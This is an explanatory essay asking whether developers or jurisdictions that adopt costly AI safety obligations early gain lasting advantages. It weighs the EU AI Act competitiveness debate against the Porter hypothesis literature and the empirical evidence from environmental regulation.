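# Do early adopters of costly AI safety obligations gain lasting advantages?

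## What is being claimed, and what would count as a lasting advantage?

A safety obligation is a duty to test, document, limit or delay a product for safety reasons. Many now apply to artificial intelligence (AI), and some are set by law. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets duties for developers according to how much harm their systems could do. Other obligations are voluntary, such as a developer's promise to run certain tests on its strongest models before releasing them. Meeting these obligations takes money and staff time and slows developers down. The question is whether developers that accept them first fall behind less careful rivals or gain something those rivals cannot easily match. Economists have argued over the same question about pollution rules since 1991, when Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed that strict environmental regulation can make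 the companies it covers more competitive.

In AI the argument is mostly about Europe, which legislated early and has few leading developers. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, made an influential case against its rules in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024). He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks, and concluded that the EU's stance towards tech companies "hampers innovation". He argued that only larger companies, which often come from outside the EU, can bear the cost of complying. A year later he wanted a pause on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI in places where errors can do serious harm, such as hiring or medical devices (Markeviciute, 2025). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, took up his findings in *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows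 Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) and warned that without bold steps Europe "risks being left behind".

Draghi's diagnosis is less one-sided than this use of it suggests. He traced Europe's weakness in digital technology to a static industrial structure. Over two decades, the biggest American spenders on research changed from car and drug makers to software and digital companies, while in Europe car makers remained the biggest spenders.

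Anu Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, goes further and denies that regulation is where the problem lies. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, grants the gap itself: American companies hold 73% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, European ones less than 4%. She traces it to a fragmented European market, thin capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and the lack of an immigration policy that would bring in foreign talent. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, accept part of each case. They think EU rules have helped European firms in chemicals and green technology, where those firms were already strong, and have mostly failed to produce strong ones in digital markets. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave their project support or input.)

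Critics of early rules currently have momentum in Brussels. On 30 November 2026, the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy gave the European Commission a blueprint for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

### Who adopts and who pays

An early adopter is a firm or jurisdiction that takes on a safety obligation before its main rivals do. A developer that volunteers to delay a release for extra tests bears a cost that its competitors don't. Customers also know that it can drop the promise once keeping it starts to hurt its business. A law, by contrast, binds both local and foreign firms that sell in the jurisdiction, so it doesn't necessarily put local firms at a disadvantage at home. But it can weaken them abroad, where they may compete with firms that never had to comply. It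 also burdens small companies more than large ones if both face the same paperwork.

ITIF's more recent writing shows that the government adopting a rule and the companies paying for it can be in different places. Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act falls chiefly on American companies. The Act puts stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and of the 12 developers probably above that threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots take more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Fines run up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a large firm could be fined heavily even if its AI business is small. Nagrath infers that China gains, since its developers sell little in Europe. That may be right, but it is a different complaint from the one ITIF made in 2024. A rule whose costs land mostly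 on foreign companies does not obviously hold European companies back against them. Both complaints could be right, because a small European firm may suffer more from a smaller bill, but they need separate evidence.

The answer also depends on which rules are counted as AI safety obligations. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* opens with the 590,000 engineering hours that Meta spent complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equivalent to 355 engineers working for a year. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law, so those hours don't measure how much work it takes to test a model for dangerous behaviour.

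### The Porter hypothesis

According to the Porter hypothesis, strict and well-designed regulation can spur innovation that repays the cost of compliance. Porter wrote in 1991 that strict environmental rules "often enhance" a competitive advantage over rivals (quoted in Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*). Nearly all economists had assumed the reverse, reasoning that if firms have already found the cheapest way to make their product, any new constraint must raise their costs. Porter and Claas van der Linde rejected that static picture in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment* (1995) and treated competitiveness as a matter of continual innovation.

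The economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer divided the claim into three versions in 1997. The weak version is that regulation spurs innovation of some kind. The strong version is that the innovation more than repays the cost of complying. The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a goal and leave the method to the firm, do this better than rules that prescribe the method. Suppose a testing rule costs a developer €10 million a year and its engineers, while complying, find a fault whose repair saves €6 million. That saving, called an innovation offset, fits the weak version but not the strong one, which would need an offset above €10 million. Meyers and de Streel use "narrow" differently, to mean that rules merely steer innovation in a new direction. They share the common view that the weak version has reasonable support and the strong version remains controversial.

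Even the strong version falls short of a lasting advantage, because it compares a firm with how the same firm would have done without the rule, not with its rivals. Suppose the saving is €12 million. If rivals can read about the repair and copy it without paying for the tests, the regulated firm has recovered its money but gained no advantage over them. Conversely, a firm can lose money on an obligation and still gain an advantage if its rivals later face the same duty and need years to meet it. That head start would be a first-mover advantage, a gain from acting before rivals that they cannot quickly copy.

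### Four outcomes and the test of durability

An early adopter may end up with stronger capabilities, influence over standards, or trust, or it may end up behind its rivals. Some of these outcomes can happen together, and each needs a measurable sign.

| Outcome | Sign for a firm | Sign for a jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger capabilities | Its products gain on rivals' in common tests, or do the same work more cheaply | Its firms produce a growing share of leading models or high-quality patents |
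| Influence over standards | Rivals or lawmakers adopt its test methods | Other governments copy its law, or firms apply its rules worldwide |
| Trust | Cautious buyers, such as hospitals and banks, pay more or sign sooner | People and businesses take up AI faster than in similar places |
| Falling behind | It releases later and loses customers or staff | Investment and founders leave, and products launch late or never |

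For trust, the table lists purchases and leaves out opinion polls, because it costs nothing to tell a pollster that safety matters.

"Advantage" is too vague a word here, because an early adopter can gain influence without gaining capability. Meyers and de Streel give a case where the two went together. After the EU mandated the GSM standard for mobile phones, Nokia and Ericsson, which had worked closely on its development, became world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s. EU digital rules have also spread abroad, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, did not bring the thriving European privacy technology industry that lawmakers wanted. European digital regulation therefore counts as a success if the measure is how many laws copied it, but as a failure if the measure is how many companies it produced.

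Europe shows many signs of falling behind, but their cause is unclear. By Draghi's count, founders started 147 "unicorns" (start-ups that later reached a value of over $1 billion) in Europe between 2008 and 2021, and 40 have moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. They may have left because of European rules, or to find bigger investors and a bigger market.

A gain lasts only if it survives copying, which is hard in AI. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel in March 2026, cites an estimate that the best Chinese models were two months behind. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses such figures to argue that governments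 should not drop safety rules for the sake of a lead, because they would give up lasting protection for an edge that vanishes within a year. This is a good argument, but it also applies to a lead won through better testing, which should disappear soon too unless it rests on something slower to copy than software. A long record of safe operation might qualify, or a body of law that other countries have built on.

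The gain must also go to the party that paid. When one developer works out a way to test models for dangerous knowledge and publishes it, every other developer can use it for free. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit of one party's spending that others receive without paying. Safety itself is often a spillover, because the people a careful developer protects may not be its customers. A rule can therefore be worth having even if it gives nobody a competitive advantage. *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (Bruegel, 2025) makes a related point about privacy. The GDPR raises the cost of data for European firms by design, because it restricts what they may collect. European voters may think the protection is worth that cost, which would justify the law but would not show that moving early gave those firms an advantage.

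### Why a plain comparison misleads

Rich countries regulate more than poor ones, and successful firms can better afford to take on obligations voluntarily. A profitable developer can pay for a safety team and wait through an extra month of testing. Comparisons of countries or firms with and without obligations will therefore tend to make the obligations look good for business even if they have no effect. This is a selection problem, because whatever led some to adopt the obligations also affects how well they do.

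A comparison between Europe and America is biased in the opposite direction. The EU regulates technology more heavily and has weaker tech firms, which makes regulation look harmful, but the two also differ in all four of Bradford's factors. Having weaker tech firms may even encourage regulation, since there are fewer tech giants to lobby against new laws.

Bruegel notes that Europe's share of the world's high-tech research spending fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% ten years later, while the American share fell from 55% to 53%. The GDPR and the AI Act came later, so they cannot have caused Europe's decline in that period, though they could have added to it since. Bruegel also cites China, which has strong models despite strict controls on content and data. China shows that heavy regulation is compatible with success, but nobody knows how much better its developers would have done under lighter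 rules.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, used data on 33 countries over 19 years to estimate how much different factors contributed to the gap between EU and US research spending. Regulatory stringency accounted for about 2% of the gap. Industry composition, public research funding and fragmented capital markets each accounted for between 34% and 51% (the shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%). The 2% figure is less decisive than it looks because the index used to measure stringency covers product market regulation in general, so a country could be rated as lightly regulated while placing heavy duties on AI developers.

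A more direct method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a similar unregulated one. Imagine that country A requires AI developers to run safety tests and country B does not. On some measure of product quality, A's developers score 60 on average before the rule and 75 after it. B's score 50 and then 58. Going by the final scores, A leads by 17 points and the rule looks splendid. But A already led by 10. Its developers improved by 15 points while B's improved by 8 without any rule, so the estimated effect is:

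(75 − 60) − (58 − 50) = 7 points

The subtraction removes any fixed head start that A had and anything that lifted both countries equally. It still assumes that without the rule, A would have improved by 8 points, as B did, and nobody can check this directly. The assumption would fail if A's developers received a new subsidy in the same year, or if A's rule changed what companies do in B. The second problem is a real concern with EU law, because American companies that serve Europeans have to obey it too, so the United States is not a properly unregulated comparison group.

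Tomić and Dragičević made this comparison for the GDPR, using patent applications in computer security and cryptography. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, applications grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States, a European shortfall of about 25 percentage points. They then counted only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, as a proxy for high quality. These grew by 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States, a European lead of about 27 points. So the same law looks harmful or helpful depending on which patents are counted. Their test of the AI Act is much weaker because its only "after" year is 2021, when the Commission had proposed the Act but developers did not yet have any duties under it.

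Voluntary commitments are even harder to study this way. Nagrath cites a count of only a dozen developers that have trained models above the AI Act's computing threshold. If that count is right, there are very few firms to compare, and each chooses which commitments to make and when. One successful product could also obscure any effect of a safety policy.

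## How could a costly rule leave the regulated firm better off?

There are too few large AI developers for reliable statistics, but economists have worked out several ways a firm could benefit from strict pollution rules. Only some of these give the firm an advantage over its rivals. In others, all firms gain, or the firm gains at its customers' expense.

### Savings found while complying

Porter and van der Linde argued in their 1995 article that companies miss many profitable savings because managers have limited attention and poor information. Economists often assume that companies would already have found such savings. The article pointed to Green Lights, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised companies on saving electricity. Of the lighting upgrades that companies reported, nearly 80% paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made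 them before joining. This is good evidence that companies overlook savings, but weaker evidence for strict rules, because the companies had volunteered and the EPA mostly gave them advice.

On their account, regulation can serve six purposes. It can show companies where they are probably wasting resources. Reporting duties make managers measure what they had ignored. One chemical producer believed it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. A US law of 1986 required more than 20,000 plants to report their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals, and such duties often lead plants to pollute less even though they don't have to. A firm rule also makes investment in cleaner methods less risky, and it puts pressure on organisations to change. It stops competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping the investment while the new methods are still expensive. Finally, where the savings don't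 cover the cost, the environment will not improve without regulation. This last purpose is a concession, since it concerns firms that lose money.

Porter and van der Linde divided innovation offsets into product offsets, where compliance leads to a better or cheaper product, and process offsets, where it leads to a more efficient way of making the product. Raytheon, an American electronics company, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this was impossible, but they eventually found a reusable cleaning agent that improved the average quality of the boards and cost less to use.

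Dow Chemical used caustic soda to clean an acidic gas and evaporated the resulting wastewater in ponds, until regulators made it close them. Its engineers then found that washing the gas with water first let them use less caustic soda and reuse part of the waste as a raw material. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for violating its water discharge permits. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000 and only made it compliant. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a system that purified and recycled its plating water. Its water use fell from 500,000 gallons a week to 500, and it saved over $115,000 a year. Because the recycled water was cleaner than city water, the plating also improved and Robbins rejected fewer pieces. The savings would have covered the system's cost in about two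 years even without the threat of closure.

In a fourth case, new standards led Ciba-Geigy to re-examine the wastewater of its dye plant in New Jersey, and the resulting changes raised the plant's yield by 40% and saved $740,000 a year. Porter and van der Linde add in a footnote that the plant ultimately closed. They maintain that the case still illustrates how regulatory pressure produces innovation, which is fair, but it also shows that a firm can find a real offset without gaining a lasting advantage.

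They also drew on somewhat broader data from the research organisation INFORM, which had studied 181 waste-reduction measures at 29 chemical plants and found that only one had raised costs on balance. But the plants had chosen to carry out these measures, and managers rarely choose projects they expect to lose money on. The most commonly reported motive was the cost of waste disposal, followed by regulation.

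The argument depends heavily on pollution being waste. The company has paid for any chemical that leaves through its chimney. AI safety obligations have no such built-in link to cost. Porter and van der Linde's other comparison, between pollution and product defects, applies better to AI safety. Manufacturers used to inspect for defects and repair them afterwards, until they learned it was cheaper to prevent them through better design.

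### Which rules, and how early?

Porter and van der Linde claimed only that some strict rules leave companies better off. They set three principles for a good rule: it should leave the method to industry, encourage continuous improvement instead of locking in one technology, and create as little uncertainty as possible at every stage. American laws that demanded the "best available technology" violated these principles, because once officials have named the best technology, nobody has much reason to look for a better one. They also suggested that regulators promise to keep a standard in place for, say, five years, so that companies would spend the time redesigning their products instead of lobbying.

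They preferred strict rules to lax ones within such a framework. A company can meet a lax rule by fitting a filter at the end of the pipe, which costs money and improves nothing else. A strict rule may force it to rethink the whole process, which is where the large savings are. So a stricter rule could have a lower net cost.

These conditions make the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to refute. If a rule proves expensive, a defender can always reply that it was badly designed, as Porter and van der Linde thought many American rules were.

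Porter and van der Linde argued that an early national standard helps domestic firms only if it anticipates where other countries are heading. The US Superfund law, for example, made American companies expert at cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites, but that expertise does little for them abroad if no other country adopts similar requirements. They therefore advised the United States to stay "slightly ahead" of other countries, since a standard too far ahead, or too different in kind, would lead industry to innovate in the wrong direction. They admitted that critics had some basis for doubting whether officials can predict foreign regulation better than companies can. But they answered that governments have more resources for the task, and that American rules also influence what other countries do.

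### Why would a firm need to be forced?

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They argued that a profit-seeking firm should make any profitable change without being told to. If firms do miss such changes, they doubted that officials, who know less about the business than its managers, could find them. They regarded offsets as special cases and concluded that the benefits of a cleaner environment have to justify the costs of environmental rules.

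They compared the $102 billion that the United States spent on pollution control in 1992 with estimated offsets of less than $2 billion, according to *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange. With hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the country, they argued, it would be strange if nobody could find a few that had benefited. Officials at Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had used as examples all told them that environmental protection was a significant net cost to their company overall.

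Company officials have an interest in saying so. Porter and van der Linde noted that the paper industry had predicted compliance costs of $16.40 a ton when the actual cost was between $4.00 and $5.50. The official estimate of offsets may also miss gains that are hard to trace to a rule, such as the better quality of Raytheon's circuit boards. But it would have to miss an enormous amount, since offsets more than fifty times as large would have been needed to cancel the cost. (And $4.00 a ton is still a cost.)

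Both sides may have described their own evidence correctly. Ambec and colleagues report an explanation by the economist David Popp, based on how uneven the returns to research are. A few projects save a great deal of money and most save little. Researchers who collect case studies will therefore find firms whose savings exceed the whole cost of a rule, even though the rule has a net cost across the economy. For a firm deciding whether to accept an obligation early, the average is the safer guide, because the firm can't know in advance whether it will save as much as Dow did.

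In *Can Environmental Regulations be Good for Business?*, Ambec and Barla (2006) reviewed economists' models of why firms would have to be forced into a change that benefits them. They found that the models assume either that managers do not maximise profit, or that the market has another failure besides pollution, which the rule also happens to correct.

### Managers who put things off

The simplest case is a manager who procrastinates. Suppose, with invented figures, that an improvement costs 80 this year and brings in 100 next year. A manager who values next year's money at 95% of this year's should go ahead, because 95 is more than 80. But people who procrastinate apply an extra discount to everything that isn't immediate. If that discount cuts the value of later benefits by a further 30%, the 100 is worth only 66.5 to the manager today, so the manager waits. The same manager plans to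 make the improvement next year, because the cost and the benefit are then both in the future and the extra discount affects them equally. When next year comes, the cost is immediate and the manager puts off the improvement again.

In Ambec and Barla's model, a project has cost c and benefit V, δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β is an extra one. The manager plans every project for which c < δV but carries out only those for which c < βδV. A legal deadline gets the remaining profitable projects done. Managers who know they tend to put off such projects can also bind themselves voluntarily, for example through certification under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that commits a firm to continuous improvement. In this model, unlike most of the others, a firm therefore has a reason to accept an obligation that its rivals don't have.

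It also complicates Porter and van der Linde's advice on design. Ambec and Barla point out that flexible rules may not be the best way to overcome inertia. Someone who keeps postponing a task may need a fixed date and a prescribed first step more than a free choice of method.

*A Theoretical Foundation to the Porter Hypothesis* (Ambec and Barla, 2002) presents another model, in which the problem lies between managers and shareholders. A manager runs a research project that could yield a cleaner and more productive technology, and only the manager knows whether it has succeeded. To get an honest report, the shareholders have to pay a bonus for success. They could pay a smaller bonus if they could credibly threaten to cut production, and with it the manager's pay, whenever the manager reported failure. They can't, because after a failure the cut would hurt them too and they would renegotiate.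 A pollution limit or tax makes the threat credible, since a firm stuck with the dirty technology then has to produce less. The bonus shrinks, and research becomes a better investment. The firm's profit rises if the saving exceeds the cost of complying, though part of the shareholders' gain is money the manager would otherwise have received.

Shaw and Stroup argue in *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?* that global competition has left few firms that need a costly rule to make them efficient. They compare the Porter hypothesis to an old theory in labour economics that unions would shock managers into efficiency by raising wages. Studies in the United States and Britain instead found that unionised firms had lower profits and grew more slowly. Their point about competition is a reasonable objection to the idea that most firms waste money most of the time, though competition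 may be slower to force change at a company whose products sell well anyway.

### Gains that all firms share

Other models assume that every firm is run perfectly well and that the problem is how firms react to each other. *Strategic quality competition and the Porter Hypothesis* (André, González and Porteiro, 2009) models two firms that each choose between a standard product and a greener one, then compete on price. Both can get stuck making the standard product, even though they would earn more if both went green, because neither gains by switching alone. In that case, a minimum environmental standard raises both firms' profits by making them switch together.

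The result depends on how firms compete. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Vertical Differentiation in a Cournot Industry*, changed one assumption, having firms choose how much to produce instead of what price to charge, and found that they might go green without a rule. Ambec and colleagues describe a variant by Constantatos and Herrmann in which buyers take time to notice that a product has improved. The first firm to improve its product then bears the cost immediately but has to wait for the return, a disadvantage that disappears if the rule covers every firm. Safety is probably like this in many markets, since buyers often learn how safe a product is only after years of use.

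A similar problem arises when firms learn from each other. In a model by Robert Mohr, which Ambec and Barla (2006) also review, a new technology becomes more productive as the whole industry gains experience with it. Each firm therefore wants the others to adopt it first and make the expensive mistakes. If they all wait, none of them adopts a technology that would eventually make them all richer. A rule that forces them to adopt it leaves the whole industry better off.

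These models support the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, but they are arguments for binding all firms at once. In Mohr's model, a firm that adopts early and alone pays for lessons that its rivals get for free. A developer in that position has good reason to lobby for a common rule but little reason to adopt costly safety measures voluntarily.

### Gains at a rival's expense

Simpson and Bradford (1996), in *Taxing Variable Cost*, asked whether a government could use strict regulation to take business from foreign firms. In their model, a home firm and a foreign firm compete in a market with few sellers, and research makes production both cleaner and cheaper. A tax on pollution gives the home firm a strong reason to do more research. The foreign firm then expects a low-cost competitor and produces less, so some of its profit shifts to the home firm. Without the tax, the home firm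 could not achieve this by announcing more research, because its rival would have no reason to believe it. Simpson and Bradford found that the tax has this effect only in "very special cases".

A costly rule can also help a firm by deterring a rival from racing it to adopt a technology. Kriechel and Ziesemer (2009), in *The environmental Porter hypothesis*, modelled two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology that gets cheaper every year. Each firm would save money by waiting, but would also profit from being the only one with the technology. Each therefore tries to adopt just before the other, and this race uses up the profit from being first. If the home government puts a small tax on not adopting, the home firm is certain to adopt first, so the foreign firm stops racing and the home firm earns more than it would have without the tax. A larger tax cuts the home firm's profit, and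 if it would have adopted first anyway, any tax leaves it worse off.

So even in a model that favours early regulation, the benefit depends on the rule being mild and on the race having been close. Trade also limits the benefit. *Environmental Regulations and Green Innovation* (Langinier, Martínez-Zarzoso and RayChaudhuri, 2024) models a strict country that trades with a lax one. As the strict country raises its pollution tax, its firm invests more in clean technology up to a point, then less, because it loses sales to the untaxed or lightly taxed competitor and has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of research. The firm can earn royalties by licensing its technology to the foreign rival, but this also lowers the rival's tax bill and reduces the firm's market share.

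Firms can also respond to a costly rule by leaving. *Porter Hypothesis vs. Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (André, Ranocchia and Rubio, 2025) models two firms that can each invest in clean technology, pay a pollution tax, or move to a country without one. Depending on the costs, both may invest, both may leave, or they may make almost any other combination of choices. A tax can lead both to stay and invest where an equally strict limit on emissions would not, which supports the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, but the tax also makes it more likely that both will leave.

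A firm can also profit from a rule without innovating, if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Shaw and Stroup's example is the protection of the northern spotted owl, which drastically reduced logging in America's public forests. Timber prices rose, which helped companies like Weyerhaeuser that cut most of their timber on their own land. Weyerhaeuser's chairman supported the rules enthusiastically.

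Size can have the same effect as owning land. The same paperwork is a greater burden for small companies, so a large one may be better off under the rule even after paying to comply. Ambec and colleagues describe a related effect in pollution markets, where governments sometimes give free permits to existing polluters. Newcomers then face higher costs than existing firms, which weakens competition.

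These gains can last a long time because rivals can't avoid a fixed cost by copying the firm. But they come from customers who pay higher prices and from competitors who never enter the market. The public may be worse off unless the rule also makes people safer, and a company's support for a rule is poor evidence that it does. A more informative test is whether the company would still profit from the rule if its rivals could comply just as cheaply.

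### When does going first pay?

The firm's gain depends mostly on whether rivals will later face the same obligation and how fast they will catch up. Kriechel and Ziesemer mention a model by Feess and Taistra in which foreign regulators copy a home country's rule only with some probability, and a small example shows how much depends on that probability. Its figures are invented and ignore discounting, so money counts the same whenever it arrives.

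A firm takes on an obligation early, at a cost of 30. With probability p, its rivals later have to meet the obligation too. The firm then has an advantage because it already has the staff, methods and records that they still lack. This advantage is worth 12 in the first year and shrinks as the rivals copy the firm. If they never face the obligation, the advantage is worth nothing.

If the edge shrinks by 20% a year, it brings in 12, then 9.6, then 7.68 and so on, for a total of 12 / 0.2 = 60. On average the firm gains 60p and pays 30, so going first is profitable if p is above 0.5. If the edge shrinks by 50% a year, the total is only 24, so going first loses money even if the rivals are certain to follow.

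Now let the firm also find innovation offsets worth 12, which it keeps whatever happens to its rivals. Its net cost falls to 18.

| | Edge shrinks 20% a year | Edge shrinks 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total edge if rivals face the obligation | 60 | 24 |
| Break-even p without offsets | 0.5 | None: going first never pays |
| Break-even p with offsets of 12 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The offsets cover less than half of the cost, but they make it possible for an early adopter to profit when rivals copy quickly. Without them, adopting early can't be profitable once rivals erode more than 40% of the advantage each year, however likely those rivals are to face the obligation.

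A bet can also be good without bringing a lasting advantage. With the slower rate of copying and no offsets, the firm doesn't recover its 30 until the fourth year after its rivals come under the rule, and by the sixth year its advantage is worth less than 4. Discounting would give the early cost even more weight.

In the example, p is a matter of luck, but an early adopter may be able to change it. A firm can offer its test methods to lawmakers, and a government with a large market can press other governments to follow, as Porter and van der Linde thought the United States could. A small country that regulates first mostly has to guess which rules other countries will adopt.

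## Did strict environmental rules make firms more productive?

Economists have tested the Porter hypothesis mainly on factories and power plants, because governments have regulated their pollution for decades and collected data on the cost. Tests of the strong version usually measure productivity, which is how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. This somewhat understates the benefits of the rules. When a plant buys a filter, the filter counts as an input but the cleaner air doesn't count as output, so measured productivity falls even if the filter benefits the neighbours by more than it cost. Productivity is still a reasonable way to check whether the firm itself recovered its costs.

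### More research, but perhaps less of something else

The weak version, that rules spur innovation, has the best support. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Jaffe and Palmer used data on American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. They compared each industry with its own past and found that when its spending on pollution control rose by 1%, its research spending rose by about 0.15% soon afterwards. But when they compared industries with each other, those that spent more on pollution control did less research. This is the selection problem again, since high-tech industries do a lot of research and have relatively little pollution to control.

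Jaffe and Palmer found no significant change in the number of patents. The extra research may have produced little, or the patent data may have been too crude to show what it produced. The US patent office sorts patents by technology, so a car maker's patent on an electronic fuel controller counts towards the electronics industry. Jaffe and Palmer also counted patents of every kind. Ambec and colleagues list eight studies that counted only environmental patents, and all eight found a positive link between those patents and regulation.

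A firm can file more green patents without becoming more innovative overall. A company that moves ten engineers from product design to pollution control will probably file more patents on pollution control and fewer on its products. Jaffe and Palmer could not tell whether the research they measured had been diverted from other work in this way or reflected the fresh thinking that Porter had in mind.

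David Popp found that strict limits on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides led to many more patents on pollution control in the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Ambec and colleagues. But the new patents cited earlier ones from abroad, so a country that acted later could build on the work of those that acted first. American emission standards for cars helped domestic firms more, raising their patenting relative to that of foreign competitors. That suggests a national lead in research, though not necessarily in sales.

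### The refineries of Los Angeles

The best-known evidence for the strong version comes from oil refineries. Los Angeles had some of the worst air in the United States, so the local regulator imposed much stricter rules than refineries faced elsewhere. *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Berman and Bui, 1998) matched 11 of these rules to census data on individual plants. When a new rule took effect, the average refinery invested about $3 million to comply, and each later tightening cost it about $5 million.

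Productivity at the Los Angeles refineries rose by about 3 percentage points between 1987 and 1992, even though they were spending the most on compliance in those years, while it fell in the rest of the country. A difference-in-differences comparison gives Los Angeles a relative gain of 5 points. The gain came from improvements inside the plants, not from the closure of unproductive ones. Engineers told Berman and Bui that they had redesigned their processes to comply, for example by generating electricity from waste gases.

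The estimate is very imprecise, however. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it, is 7 points, so the data are compatible with no gain. Berman and Bui reply that the refineries were spending about 2% of their output on pollution control, so under the usual theory productivity should have fallen by 2 points, not stayed the same. They add that a gain would have had to reach 13 or 14 points to be statistically significant, and that a gain of this size would be absurd. This is a fair defence of their result, but it also means their data could not have settled the question. Ambec and colleagues later summarised the study as showing "significantly higher productivity" in Los Angeles, which is too strong for these figures. The Los Angeles refineries had fallen behind the national average in the 1980s and by 1992 had only caught up with it.

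Berman and Bui suggest that refineries elsewhere didn't adopt the new methods, even if they were profitable, because they were waiting to see whether the technology worked and whether the rules would spread. They note the "obvious advantage to being a follower rather than a leader". Refineries sell mostly to local customers, so the ones in Los Angeles competed mainly with each other, under the same rules. Even if the gain was real, it was an innovation offset and gave none of them an advantage over a rival.

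Refineries may also be an unusually favourable case. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) estimated that air quality rules cut productivity by 4.8% at polluting plants in regulated areas. That cost manufacturers about $21 billion a year, or 8.8% of their profits. The exception was the rules on carbon monoxide, which appeared to raise productivity, especially at refineries.

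### Do the gains come later?

Porter's argument is about innovation, which takes time, yet many studies compare regulation and productivity in the same year. Paul Lanoie and two colleagues allowed for a delay in a 2008 study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec. Stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and raised it more in the third and fourth, which more than made up for the initial loss. The gains were greater in sectors that faced more outside competition. In 2013, Ambec and colleagues, including Lanoie, described the 2008 study as the only one to have followed the effect over a long period.

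Lanoie was also involved in a 2011 study that tested the whole chain from regulation to innovation to profit, using a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries. Companies that thought their regulation was strict did more environmental innovation, and this innovation improved their business performance. But the regulation also had a direct negative effect on performance, and this was larger. So the companies recovered part of the cost of the rules and lost money overall, which fits the weak version and contradicts the strong one. (The study relied on managers' own view of how strict their rules were, and managers of struggling firms may be quicker to call a rule strict.)

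*Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, a much larger study from the European Central Bank, found no recovery like the one in Quebec. Benatti, Groiss and colleagues followed nearly three million firms in six countries between 2003 and 2019. Few firms report their carbon emissions, so the researchers trained a machine learning model on those that do and used it to sort the rest into high and low polluters. They then tracked productivity for five years after each tightening of environmental policy.

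A large tightening of environmental rules barely affected productivity growth at low polluters. At high polluters, it cut growth over five years by about 4 percentage points, nearly a third of the roughly 13% the typical firm among them would otherwise have achieved. Very large polluters were an exception, and their productivity was growing faster three years after the change. Firms with more of their own capital and more patents also coped better. Benatti and colleagues reject the claim that stricter rules make firms in general more productive. However, they think five years may be too short to see the gains, because they found in related work that stricter policy leads to more green patents.

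In a secondary analysis relevant to going first, Benatti and colleagues split the six countries into a more regulated group (France, Germany and Italy) and a less regulated one (Belgium, Portugal and Spain). In the less regulated group, the harm to polluting firms was no longer statistically significant after five years. Benatti and colleagues suggest that these firms may have adapted faster by using the experience and technology of firms in stricter countries. With only three countries in each group, this is weak evidence at best, but it agrees with what refinery engineers told Berman and Bui.

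### What two thousand estimates add up to

Because results are mixed, anyone can find a study to support either side, which is harder to do with a meta-analysis that combines many studies. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pools over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications of how environmental regulation affects productivity or competitiveness. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of countries, states or regions than in studies of plants, firms or industries.

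Cohen and Tubb's study has already been misreported in the debate on AI. Abiri writes that a meta-analysis of 58 international studies confirms that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation", and cites Cohen and Tubb in a footnote as finding that strict but flexible regulation "typically raises productivity". Their own summary gives a different number of studies and doesn't call a productivity gain typical. Abiri may have confused their study with *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 58 papers and found a positive overall effect on green innovation. Abiri's claim about innovation is therefore roughly right but cites the wrong paper, and the footnote's claim about productivity is wrong.

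Cohen and Tubb call their findings "consistent with the strong version" of the hypothesis, which makes it easier to mistake the findings for confirmation. They mean that rules might lead to innovation and eventually make a whole country more competitive. Their results don't rule this out, but that is much weaker than confirming it.

Abiri doesn't need the stronger claim. The argument is aimed at people who think safety rules cripple an industry, and if environmental rules had regularly done that, the damage should be obvious in two thousand estimates. But the absence of a significant effect is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the effect may have been tiny or the data may have been too noisy to detect a large one, as in Los Angeles.

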